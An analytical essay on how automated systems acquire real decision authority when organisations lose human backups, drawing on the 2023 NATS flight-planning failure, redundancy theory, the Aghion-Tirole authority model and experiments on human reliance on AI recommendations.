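# How automated systems gain decision authority when organisations lose their human backups

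## Formal authority, real authority and the role of backups

Many organisations run automated systems supervised by a person who has the right to reject their output. A benefits officer may set aside a fraud flag, and a pilot may disconnect the autopilot. This right has an effect only if the person has time to look, knows how to do the work, and has some information that did not come from the system. When those conditions are lost, the system makes the decision in practice, although the person keeps the formal right to overrule it. Writers on organisation theory, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and AI governance have all described this kind of drift. A staff cut or a software upgrade, which may be sensible in itself, can cause it without anyone deciding that the machine should be in charge.

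Backups are the usual protection. A failure in British air traffic control shows that the kind of backup an organisation has kept matters a great deal.

### The flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

To cross controlled airspace, an airline files a flight plan giving the aircraft, speed and route. In the UK these plans go to NATS (En Route) Plc, or NERL, the main provider of air traffic control. NERL's FPRSA-R system picks out the part of each route that crosses UK airspace and passes it towards the controllers' screens. On the morning of 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, that system stopped. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, appointed a four-member panel, whose *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) is the main outside account.

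The flight plan that caused the trouble was valid. It described a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and its route included a navigation point at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, with the code DVL. Deauville in France has the same code. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the software discarded two candidates that were not in the airline's original plan, then tried Deauville. It searched the original plan for DVL and found the entry for Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep false data from reaching controllers.

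The standby system took over at once, received the same plan and failed in the same way. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. They had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. NERL and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the standby existed mainly to cover hardware faults and broken connections. It was a good backup for those problems, but it couldn't protect against a mistake in the code because its own code contained the same mistake.

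Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. NERL's control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, enough to correct the few plans that the system rejects on a normal day. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, whereas the system handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak. The other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody had trained the staff there to enter full plans. Stored flight data covered the next four hours, but it became outdated as aircraft changed speed and route, so most of what staff entered was for flights already in the air. NERL limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost between £75 million and £100 million. The panel found no safety incident resulting directly from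 the failure and credited NERL's staff for that.

NATS, NERL's parent group, says in its own investigation that staff did most of this work by hand in the late 1990s, that the group automated most of it in 2004, and that the current system dates from 2018. NERL estimated that matching 80% of the system's output by hand through the busiest seven months would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more typing errors. The panel accepted that this was not justified. By a rough calculation, the 2023 failure cost as much as seven to nine years of such a roster. The saving was still defensible, because the system had run for nearly five years without causing a delay and the roster would have recovered only part of the loss.

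Another safeguard was lost without anyone considering whether it was needed. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software contained a check that would have flagged the plan as nonsensical and set it aside for manual handling while the system processed the rest. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NERL had not known the check existed.

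The standby and the typists therefore protected against different failures. The standby could handle as much traffic as the main system, but it ran the same faulty search. The typists entered routes by hand and so did not depend on that search, but they could cover less than a tenth of the traffic. If a manager at Swanwick had begun to distrust the system on some earlier day, the manager would have had the right to order it off, but doing so would have removed more than nine-tenths of the processing capacity in the middle of summer. Few people would use that right on a suspicion. The example is limited because FPRSA-R does clerical work, and controllers kept command of the aircraft throughout. The failure exposed a dependence that can shift authority, but in work that involved little authority to begin with.

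### Authority and redundancy

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known model on this distinction to describe a boss and a better-informed subordinate, but it applies just as well to a person and a program. Someone who approves proposals without the information to judge them has only formal authority.

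Organisations can also transfer real authority openly. In deliberate delegation, someone entitled to make the choice explicitly decides to let a system decide, as when a bank's board lets a program approve small loans. The choice may be a bad one, but critics know whom to ask for the reasons.

Redundancy, in the engineering sense, means people, skills, records or procedures beyond what normal operation needs that can check or replace another part. Each of these is a backup. The related term slack means spare time, staff or money that lets an organisation examine a problem or absorb a shock. Fallback capacity is how much of the work people can still do when the system is off. At NERL it was about 8% of a busy hour's work.

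Organisations have several kinds of backup and can lose them in different ways. A second person can notice what the first has missed and say so. Losing that person usually shows in a budget, because they draw a salary. Another kind of backup is retained skill, the ability to do the task unaided, which has no budget line. It can fade while everyone stays in post, which is called skill erosion, or leave with the people who have it. The CAA panel expected the expertise that sustains NERL's older systems to be effectively unavailable by 2030, because the staff who have it will have retired.

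An independent record is information that did not pass through the system, such as a paper log or a raw sensor reading. It makes an independent check possible, which is a judgement based on separate information, so that it does not repeat the error it is meant to catch. Spare time is the interval between a system's output and its effect. At NERL, the store of flight data provided four hours. A manual procedure is a way of doing the job by hand, with the equipment and practice it requires. NERL had a manual procedure that used seven terminals.

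These kinds depend on each other. A second person who sees only the system's own summary adds a signature but very little scrutiny. Scrutiny falls further when reviewers develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. The number of people in a review chain is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny unless one also knows what each of them can see.

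### Landau's case for duplication

The classic defence of redundancy in organisations is the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". It opens with a pilot who lands an airliner with a damaged rudder by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau called the commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy. Administrative reformers of the time instead wanted government agencies that fitted together exactly, with no two doing the same job.

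One of Landau's two objections was that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, reproduces the passage. An error becomes visible through a mismatch, for example between two figures worked out by different people. If only one unit can produce the figure, a wrong figure looks the same as a right one. Landau compared a policy to an experiment, which needs a control, and wanted competing approaches to run separately and at the same time. He warned that if managers settle on one approach too early in the name of economy, "the economy will be false and the control a ritual".

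The other objection concerned reliability. The mathematician John von Neumann had proved that a system with enough duplication can be more reliable than any of its parts, and Landau stressed how few extra parts this takes, because adding them one at a time multiplies reliability. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* contrasts this with a process that has no duplication. If the process has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole works only 36.6% of the time. The post blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system for stripping out duplicates. A reader commented that the same system had paid for the nuclear triad, three separate means of delivering nuclear weapons, because analysts had concluded that the Soviet threat required that much assurance. The correction is fair. Planners will buy redundancy when someone has stated how reliable the result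 must be, but it is more vulnerable to cuts when nobody has.

Landau held his position just as firmly in later work. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, he and Chisholm described efficiency as the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration.

Field evidence came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1984 they began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents, including nuclear power stations, air traffic control and two US Navy aircraft carriers (Flight Safety Australia, *Safety in mind*). Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that carrier crews check each other constantly and deliberately. As aircraft come in to land, people in different parts of the ship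 listen to the same channels and repeat critical settings aloud, so that someone is likely to recognise a wrong one. Many of the listeners have done, or could do, the job they are listening to.

In the carrier study, Rochlin and colleagues were surprised at how flexibly a warship worked from day to day, given its steep formal hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. This authority was real because the sailor could see the deck directly, understood the work, and did not expect punishment for an honest false alarm.

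The carrier research gives better evidence of how overlapping checks work than of how much safety they add. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with a matching set that had bad ones. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, by its own figures, but aircraft and ships changed greatly over those sixty years. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, points out that the researchers studied units such as flight operations, which need not represent the whole organisation. It also retells the story of a gun drill that included a step nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses. Some duplication is similarly left over from an earlier need, and an organisation can remove it without losing anything.

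### How much a shared cause costs

Jonathan Bendor illustrates the arithmetic behind Landau's second argument with car brakes, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each braking circuit fails one time in ten, and the circuits are independent, two fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand. Likewise, three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

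Suppose instead that the checks share something, such as a data feed or a training course, and that 5% of each check's misses come from a shared cause that makes all the checks fail together. That cause lets through 5% of 10%, or 0.5% of all errors, however many checks there are. The remaining misses are independent, at 9.5% for each check, so three checks in a row let through 0.095³, or about 0.09%. The total is about 0.6%, six times the figure for fully independent checks. The percentages are only illustrative, but with other values, too, adding checks doesn't reduce the errors let through by the shared cause.

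| Number of checks | Errors missed if fully independent | Errors missed if 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

With a shared cause, a fourth check adds almost nothing, and no number of further checks brings the total below 0.5%. Halving the shared portion helps far more, bringing the total down to about 0.34% with three checks. For a fault in the code, practically all the misses of NERL's two systems had a shared cause, so the second system did not reduce the risk of that kind of failure.

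NERL accepted this for flight plans, citing the cost of developing and testing a second program. It uses different software in the paired systems that safety depends on most directly, such as radar and radio. Neither NERL nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that had paid for a second flight-plan program.

### Sagan's objection

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards around nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra security forces could increase the risks they were meant to reduce, and gave three ways this can happen.

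An added part can introduce a common-mode failure. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan gives the example of jet engines. An extra engine may keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also explode and disable them. Sagan supposed, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures were explosions of this kind. Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777 and concluded that two engines were safer than three or more. A safety device can also fail and cause an accident. Touran (2022) describes how, at the Fermi 1 reactor on 5 October 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a precaution against a breach of the reactor vessel broke loose and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted.

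Sagan's next mechanism is social shirking. Guards who know that others are also on watch may look less carefully, a problem that does not arise with spare pumps. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design writer Don Norman (2004) suspected social shirking in the reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in them, yet the spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman also raised a different problem, that when a safeguard gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers are the ones who prop the locked door open.

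The third mechanism is overcompensation, where people who feel protected take bigger risks. Sagan explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed a culture in which engineers had come to treat abnormal results as acceptable. Still, the managers themselves cited the second seal among their reasons.

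Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's point against Landau that guards are not interchangeable parts, but showed that Sagan's figures depended heavily on an assumption. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's total effectiveness climbs higher and then declines slowly without reaching zero. There were no public data for choosing between the two curves, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that US plants already staged. Bunn also noted an advantage of larger forces that Sagan had passed over. They can apply a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with anything critical, and a single traitor matters less among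 twenty guards than among five. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. This shows that the two mechanisms are coherent, but a simulation cannot show how strong they are in a real guard force.

Even on Sagan's pessimistic numbers, a second guard is worth having. Two guards at 60% each stop 84% of attacks between them, while one guard alone stops 75%. Protection starts to decline only with the third guard. Sagan's argument is about adding guards to a force that already has several, so it does not justify going from two checks to one. Landau's point about detection also still holds, because none of the three mechanisms helps an organisation notice an error when it has nothing to compare its results with. But adding reviewers is not enough to make an organisation reliable, because most of the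 benefit depends on the approaches running separately, as Landau had asked.

Shirking is a particular concern when one of the two guards is a machine, because the person may relax knowing the machine is there. The machine's performance does not improve to compensate.

### Computers and the loss of slack

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of the argument that computers use up an organisation's spare capacity in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). American institutions often said that they could not have coped with post-war growth without computers. Weizenbaum replied that they could have reorganised themselves, and that computers had let them avoid doing so. He argued that an institution may adopt a computer by choice, but once it has built the computer into enough of its workings, it cannot remove it without crippling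 itself. He added that after years of patching by many people, often nobody understands a large program. An organisation that depends on such a program therefore lacks the knowledge to question it.

Gene Rochlin, one of the three carrier researchers, extended the argument to networked computers in *Trapped in the Net* (1997). The book covers offices, stock markets, cockpits and warships, and its thesis is that people have given up more control to these computers than they realised. According to the publisher's cover text, "a lack of redundancy and an incredible speed of response" make it difficult for people to intervene when something goes wrong. The chapter on markets has the clearest example of lost slack. Older forms of trading had built-in delays that gave people hours or days to react. Networked markets respond almost at once, and a fall can cause further falls before anyone steps in.

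In a long and sceptical review, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1997) granted the point about markets but asked whether the change was harmful or merely new, something to which regulators would adjust. As a counterexample, he noted that his own work depended heavily on the internet and was much better for it, and that an outage meant waiting a few hours. The example is good, but Ladkin kept physically separate backups, carried current work on a laptop that was usually offline, and could have gone back to modems and telephone lines. It therefore shows only that dependence did no harm to someone whose fallback capacity was nearly complete.

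Ladkin's second criticism was of the idea that automation distances workers from their task. He could find no definition of this distance, in Rochlin or elsewhere. On some Airbus aircraft, the position of the thrust lever can represent a speed instead of an amount of engine power. Pilots usually want a particular speed, so this change arguably brings them closer to their goal. Ladkin thought Rochlin had conflated this kind of change with having the pilot watch a computer fly. He also noticed that Rochlin was inconsistent about supervision, treating it as very hard for a pilot watching an autopilot but all too effective for a manager watching employees through a network.

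The most damaging part of the review compares two disasters. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship full of advanced electronics, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter. Rochlin partly blamed the way the technology was arranged. But in 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin with the help of little more than radar and radio. Both crews rushed the identification and held to their belief despite the evidence. The Vincennes crew even disregarded correct information from the ship's electronics. Ladkin concluded that human judgement mattered far more than the equipment in both cases. Two cases could hardly show that computerisation never removes control, but they do show that anyone who blames an outcome on a missing backup has to give some reason to think the backup would have changed it.

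Ladkin concluded that the effects of computerisation depend on an organisation's goals and on the design of the particular system. If so, general claims about machines taking over will be of limited use, and one has to examine each case separately.

### Three questions

Three questions help sort the cases. The first is which backup was lost, and why. Managers may have cut a post to save money, staff may have lost a skill through disuse, or a software rewrite may have removed a check, and each loss needs a different remedy. Sometimes no important backup was lost. The system may have proved reliable enough to trust, or the work may always have been too fast for people. In those cases, lost redundancy does not explain the system's authority.

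The second question is whether anyone decided that the machine should decide. If someone entitled to make that choice did so, it is deliberate delegation, even if the choice was careless and a person still signed the form. At NERL the answer is mixed. The company openly chose to automate flight plans and could defend the size of its manual fallback with figures, but nobody chose to drop the check that disappeared in 2021.

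The practical ability to stop or fix a system may have little to do with formal title. On 28 August 2023 the engineers on site at Swanwick had broad training across dozens of systems and tried the standard restarts. The specialist on call was at home and took about an hour and a half to arrive once NERL decided that a visit was necessary. After more than three hours NERL contacted a more senior expert, who did not recognise the error message. The people who understood how the two connected systems behaved together worked for the manufacturer. NERL called them after four hours, and by the manufacturer's estimate they had a solution within 30 minutes.

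## How a supervisor loses a decision without giving it away

A supervisor who has no time to look into a proposal often does best to approve it anyway. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed that such rubber-stamping can be rational. They wanted to explain, for example, why shareholders have little control over their own board and why executives rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Their model needs only small changes to fit a person who supervises a program.

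### A boss, a subordinate and a project

A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike at first, and because some would be very bad, neither would pick one at random. Each can investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more than the last.

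The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of B. The agent's favourite would bring her αB on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, α is the probability that they have the same favourite. A principal who has done the research picks her own favourite, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent has found anything out, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because αB is better than nothing and her own guess might be disastrous. If neither has found anything out, they undertake no project.

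Her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E), where g(E) is the cost of her investigation. She does best to investigate until a little more certainty costs exactly what it is worth:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is her gain from being informed. She gets B if she is informed and αeB on average if she is not, since a proposal arrives with probability e and is worth αB to her. The right side is the marginal cost of investigating, meaning the extra cost of making her slightly more likely to find out. So she investigates more when the stakes are high, and less when the agent is well informed or shares her aims.

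Suppose she becomes overloaded and finds each hour of checking harder to spare. E falls, and she approves more proposals that she would have rejected if she had looked into them. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a loss of real authority, in which the principal "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". She keeps her formal authority and can still reverse any decision.

Adding subordinates works in the same way. With m subordinates, the right side of the condition becomes g′(mE), so each gets less attention. Urgency has a similar effect. A project can lose value while the boss studies it, so she investigates less thoroughly when its useful life is shorter. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only once it is finished.

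The advice to approve proposals without checking them depends on the basic model's assumption that a project the agent likes never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. That assumption does not always hold. A footnote in the paper considers a case where one project would cause a loss. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. Likewise, a benefits officer who cannot check a fraud flag might do better to ignore it, because a false accusation may be worse than none. The model fits best where work has to continue and refusing a proposal is disruptive, as it was with flight plans.

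### A program as the subordinate

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models. Park argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still give final approval.

Although a program has no career to advance, its proposals don't match the supervisor's aims perfectly (α is less than 1), partly because it makes errors and partly because the vendor has built priorities into it. Park compared one model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A firm that buys such a system takes on priorities that it did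 not choose and may not be able to alter.

Because software gets no private benefit from a project, one part of the original model does not apply to it. A human agent works harder when the boss interferes less, because he is more likely to get the project he wants. Overload makes a boss's promise not to meddle credible, since he lacks the time to break it, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its bosses slightly too many subordinates. Software's e depends on its developers and its data and does not rise when its supervisor is busy, so overload only reduces the organisation's control.

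A numerical example shows how large the loss can be. Let B = 1 and let the cost of investigating be cE²/2, so that the marginal cost is cE and the supervisor chooses E = (1 − αe)/c. The system's proposal stands unexamined when the supervisor is uninformed and the system has something to propose, which has probability (1 − E)e. (Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is infinitely costly at the margin. This simpler cost function breaks that assumption, but harmlessly, since E stays below 1 throughout.)

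| | E | Decisions settled by the system | Proposals overruled | Unwanted proposals approved, as a share of all decisions | Supervisor's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: α = 0.6, e = 0.5, c = 1 | 0.70 | 15% | 28% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Checking costs twice as much: c = 2 | 0.35 | 32.5% | 14% | 13% | 0.42 |
| Better system: α = e = 0.9, c = 1 | 0.19 | 73% | 2% | 7% | 0.83 |

Doubling the number of systems one person supervises has the same effect on E as doubling c. A manager who halves a review team but keeps its workload the same therefore moves from the first row to the second, probably without thinking of it as a decision about authority.

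Sharing the responsibility doesn't necessarily help. If two supervisors each bear half the stake, each leaves some of the work to the other, as Sagan's guards did. With the starting figures, the chance that at least one of them is informed is 45%, compared with 70% for a single supervisor who bears the whole stake.

### Costlier checking and justified trust

In both of the lower rows, the supervisor checks less and the system decides more. In the second row, this happens because the supervisor has lost slack. More than twice as many unwanted proposals get through, and the supervisor is worse off. In the third row, it happens because the system has improved. The system settles nearly five times as many decisions as at the start, but unwanted approvals rise only from 6% to 7% and the supervisor is much better off, so the reduced checking reflects justified trust.

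Only cases where checking became harder support the claim that organisations lose control by losing their backups. Where a system gained influence because it was accurate, hiring the old reviewers back would change few outcomes. An argument about a real case has to establish which of the two happened. The most readily available statistic, how often supervisors overrule the system, is a poor guide. Aghion and Tirole suggested using the overruling rate to measure real authority, with a correction for subordinates who do not propose what the boss would refuse. In the example the rate falls in both rows, and it falls furthest where the supervisor has least to complain about. Better evidence would be a record of whether staff or time were lost before the checking stopped, an accuracy figure from someone other than the vendor, or a trial in which reviewers get their time back.

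A reviewer who has enough time may still lack the means to judge. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, count an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. A reviewer can lose any of these powers separately. A software update that hides the underlying data makes checking harder, just as a staff cut does.

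People often check less for both reasons. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with AI users who adjusted their oversight to the time they had, the stakes, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Low stakes, which mean a small B in the model, are a separate cause. They can also result from how an organisation assigns blame, since a supervisor who will not suffer for a mistake has less reason to look for it.

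As a system becomes more accurate, its supervisors can become less able to catch its remaining errors. Human inspectors miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant goes up as the AI improves. A growing caseload can also outweigh the gain in accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

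### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. One group worked without AI. The other groups received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions stated the figure. All the recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications, because the first 12 were for practice, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

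| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

These figures add the estimated effect of each kind of AI to the average for recruiters without it. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system, a difference too large to put down to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The number of clicks, a second measure of effort, did not differ clearly between recruiters with the 85% system and those with the 75% system.

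The accuracy result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the recruiters with the worse AI did one percentage point better, which could easily be chance. Their lead was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but even that was only borderline statistically significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI.

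Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled about a quarter of the recommendations and scored 74%, so these supposedly inattentive recruiters were intervening too often. Collins also noted that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, so the accuracy figures may not have caused the difference in behaviour. He doubted that the accuracy result would replicate but was more hopeful about the result for time and effort.

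Every group in the experiment had the same kind of task, the same hour and the same bonus scheme, and none of the recruiters lost colleagues or time. Those with the better system checked less because they had better reason to trust it, so the experiment is evidence for justified trust and does not support the argument from lost slack. The result also does not fully fit the 1997 model, under which checking should be greatest when there is no subordinate to rely on. The recruiters spent longest when their subordinate, the system, was mediocre, perhaps because a doubtful recommendation gave them one more thing to weigh.

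A later and larger experiment found the same drop in effort but a smaller effect on the results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 US adults to each judge whether 30 statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and a lottery favoured those who were more accurate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. Their larger mistake was to trust their own judgement too much. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI.

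The test did not replicate the recruiter study, because its participants were untrained and its AI's confidence varied from statement to statement, whereas each recruiter had a system with one overall accuracy. It still casts doubt on the advice to give people worse AI to keep them attentive, since Agarwal and colleagues found that people did best when they saw the AI's full estimate. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. In a second stage, they tried five arrangements on new participants, and the accuracy of each came within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted. They also estimated that if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the AI in the test, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would barely improve on letting the AI decide everything.

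A rule that lets the program decide cases above a set level of confidence is deliberate delegation, because somebody has to choose that level. An organisation that has a human approve everything, and relies on them to skim the easy cases, may end up with a similar division of labour that nobody chose.

### Why organisations cut backups

Suppose a backup costs 1 million a year and prevents a loss of 30 million that would happen about once in 20 years. On average it prevents 1.5 million a year in losses, so it is worth keeping. But a manager who stays in the job for three years has an 86% chance (0.95³) of never seeing it used. The manager who cuts it saves 3 million for certain and takes about a one-in-seven risk that the loss will happen before they leave.

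The firm may also benefit from cutting the backup. If half of the loss would fall on clients, the backup saves the firm only 0.75 million a year and costs it 1 million. The firm gains 0.25 million a year by cutting it, while the firm and its clients together lose 0.5 million. Making the firm compensate its clients would restore its incentive to keep the backup, though the manager with a three-year horizon would still be tempted to cut it.

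Experience does little to correct the mistake. If the loss came once in 40 years, the backup would save the firm and its clients a combined 0.75 million a year, which is less than it costs. The chance of ten years without a loss would then be 78%. If the loss came once in 20 years, the chance would still be 60%. Ten years without a loss are therefore weak evidence that the backup is unnecessary, though they probably sound convincing in a budget meeting.

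An organisation may let its staff's skills decline even if it bears every loss in full. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Staff need practice to keep their skill, and practice costs money. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

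In one simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. Its staff then do little better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6%. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but too late for decisions made in the meantime. By the same study's arithmetic, if staff lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

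The organisation with the excellent checker has not made a mistake by its own standards, because over a long run of good and bad periods it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the mediocre checker. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, a more conscious choice than many real organisations have made. The reason to keep more skill is to have a minimum level of protection during failures, whatever the average. Regulators sometimes impose such a minimum. Gan and Gan cite the US rule that licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

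The shortfall is worse when the organisation does not bear the whole loss. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm catches 23%.

### When knowledge is shared

A reviewer who investigates a case learns about that case and usually learns something about the work in general that colleagues can use later. The reviewer has little reason to consider the benefit to colleagues when deciding how thoroughly to investigate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model of whole communities around this kind of benefit to others.

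People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is shared by everyone. Specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case and is useless without general knowledge. Effort produces both. Each generation inherits the general knowledge of the last and adds to it, but some of it goes out of date as the world changes. People work harder when they have more general knowledge to apply, because their effort then achieves more.

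When AI gives people specific advice, each person makes a better decision with less effort and is better off at that moment. But less effort also produces less new general knowledge for the next generation, which then has even less reason to make an effort. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort, general knowledge shrinks towards nothing. The AI's specific advice then becomes useless too, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

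The collapse depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that this burden is proportional to effort raised to some power, and total collapse is a stable outcome only if that power is below 1.25. With a power of 2, as in the numerical example about supervisors, general knowledge would decline as AI improved but would not disappear. The finding that good advice can reduce what a community knows therefore holds under a wider range of assumptions than the total collapse in the paper's title. The paper cites some evidence for this finding, from research showing that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after people turned to AI for the same help.

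In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objected that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and that adding a grandmother would change its main results. The objection carries some weight for organisations, because senior staff can teach juniors who no longer learn from routine work. It is less reassuring if the seniors are themselves out of practice or about to retire, as NERL's specialists were.

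A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, recommends a temporary moratorium on AI of this kind to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A hospital or a bank would find it hard to justify using a deliberately worse system. Better sharing of what people learn is a more practical remedy, and it always improves welfare in the model. An organisation could do this by having reviewers write down what they find and why they overruled the system.

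### The loop

In the 1997 model, the difficulty of checking is set by outside factors, so a supervisor who gets their time back resumes checking as before. For real people, the difficulty also depends on how much checking they have done lately. When they rely on a system, they get less practice, which makes checking slower and harder and leads them to rely on the system more.

There is evidence for each of these steps, but less for the whole cycle. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how skills decay with disuse, and on findings that people who hand one task to a tool are more likely to hand over the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that newcomers who start with AI agents may never acquire the skill. The closest evidence of how this affects checking comes from medicine. In a study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors performing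 colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) formally models the loop and attributes the long-run danger to the link between reliance, which grows when the AI performs well, and skill, which fades without use. In the model, the long-run outcome for a person depends on the skill and reliance they started with.

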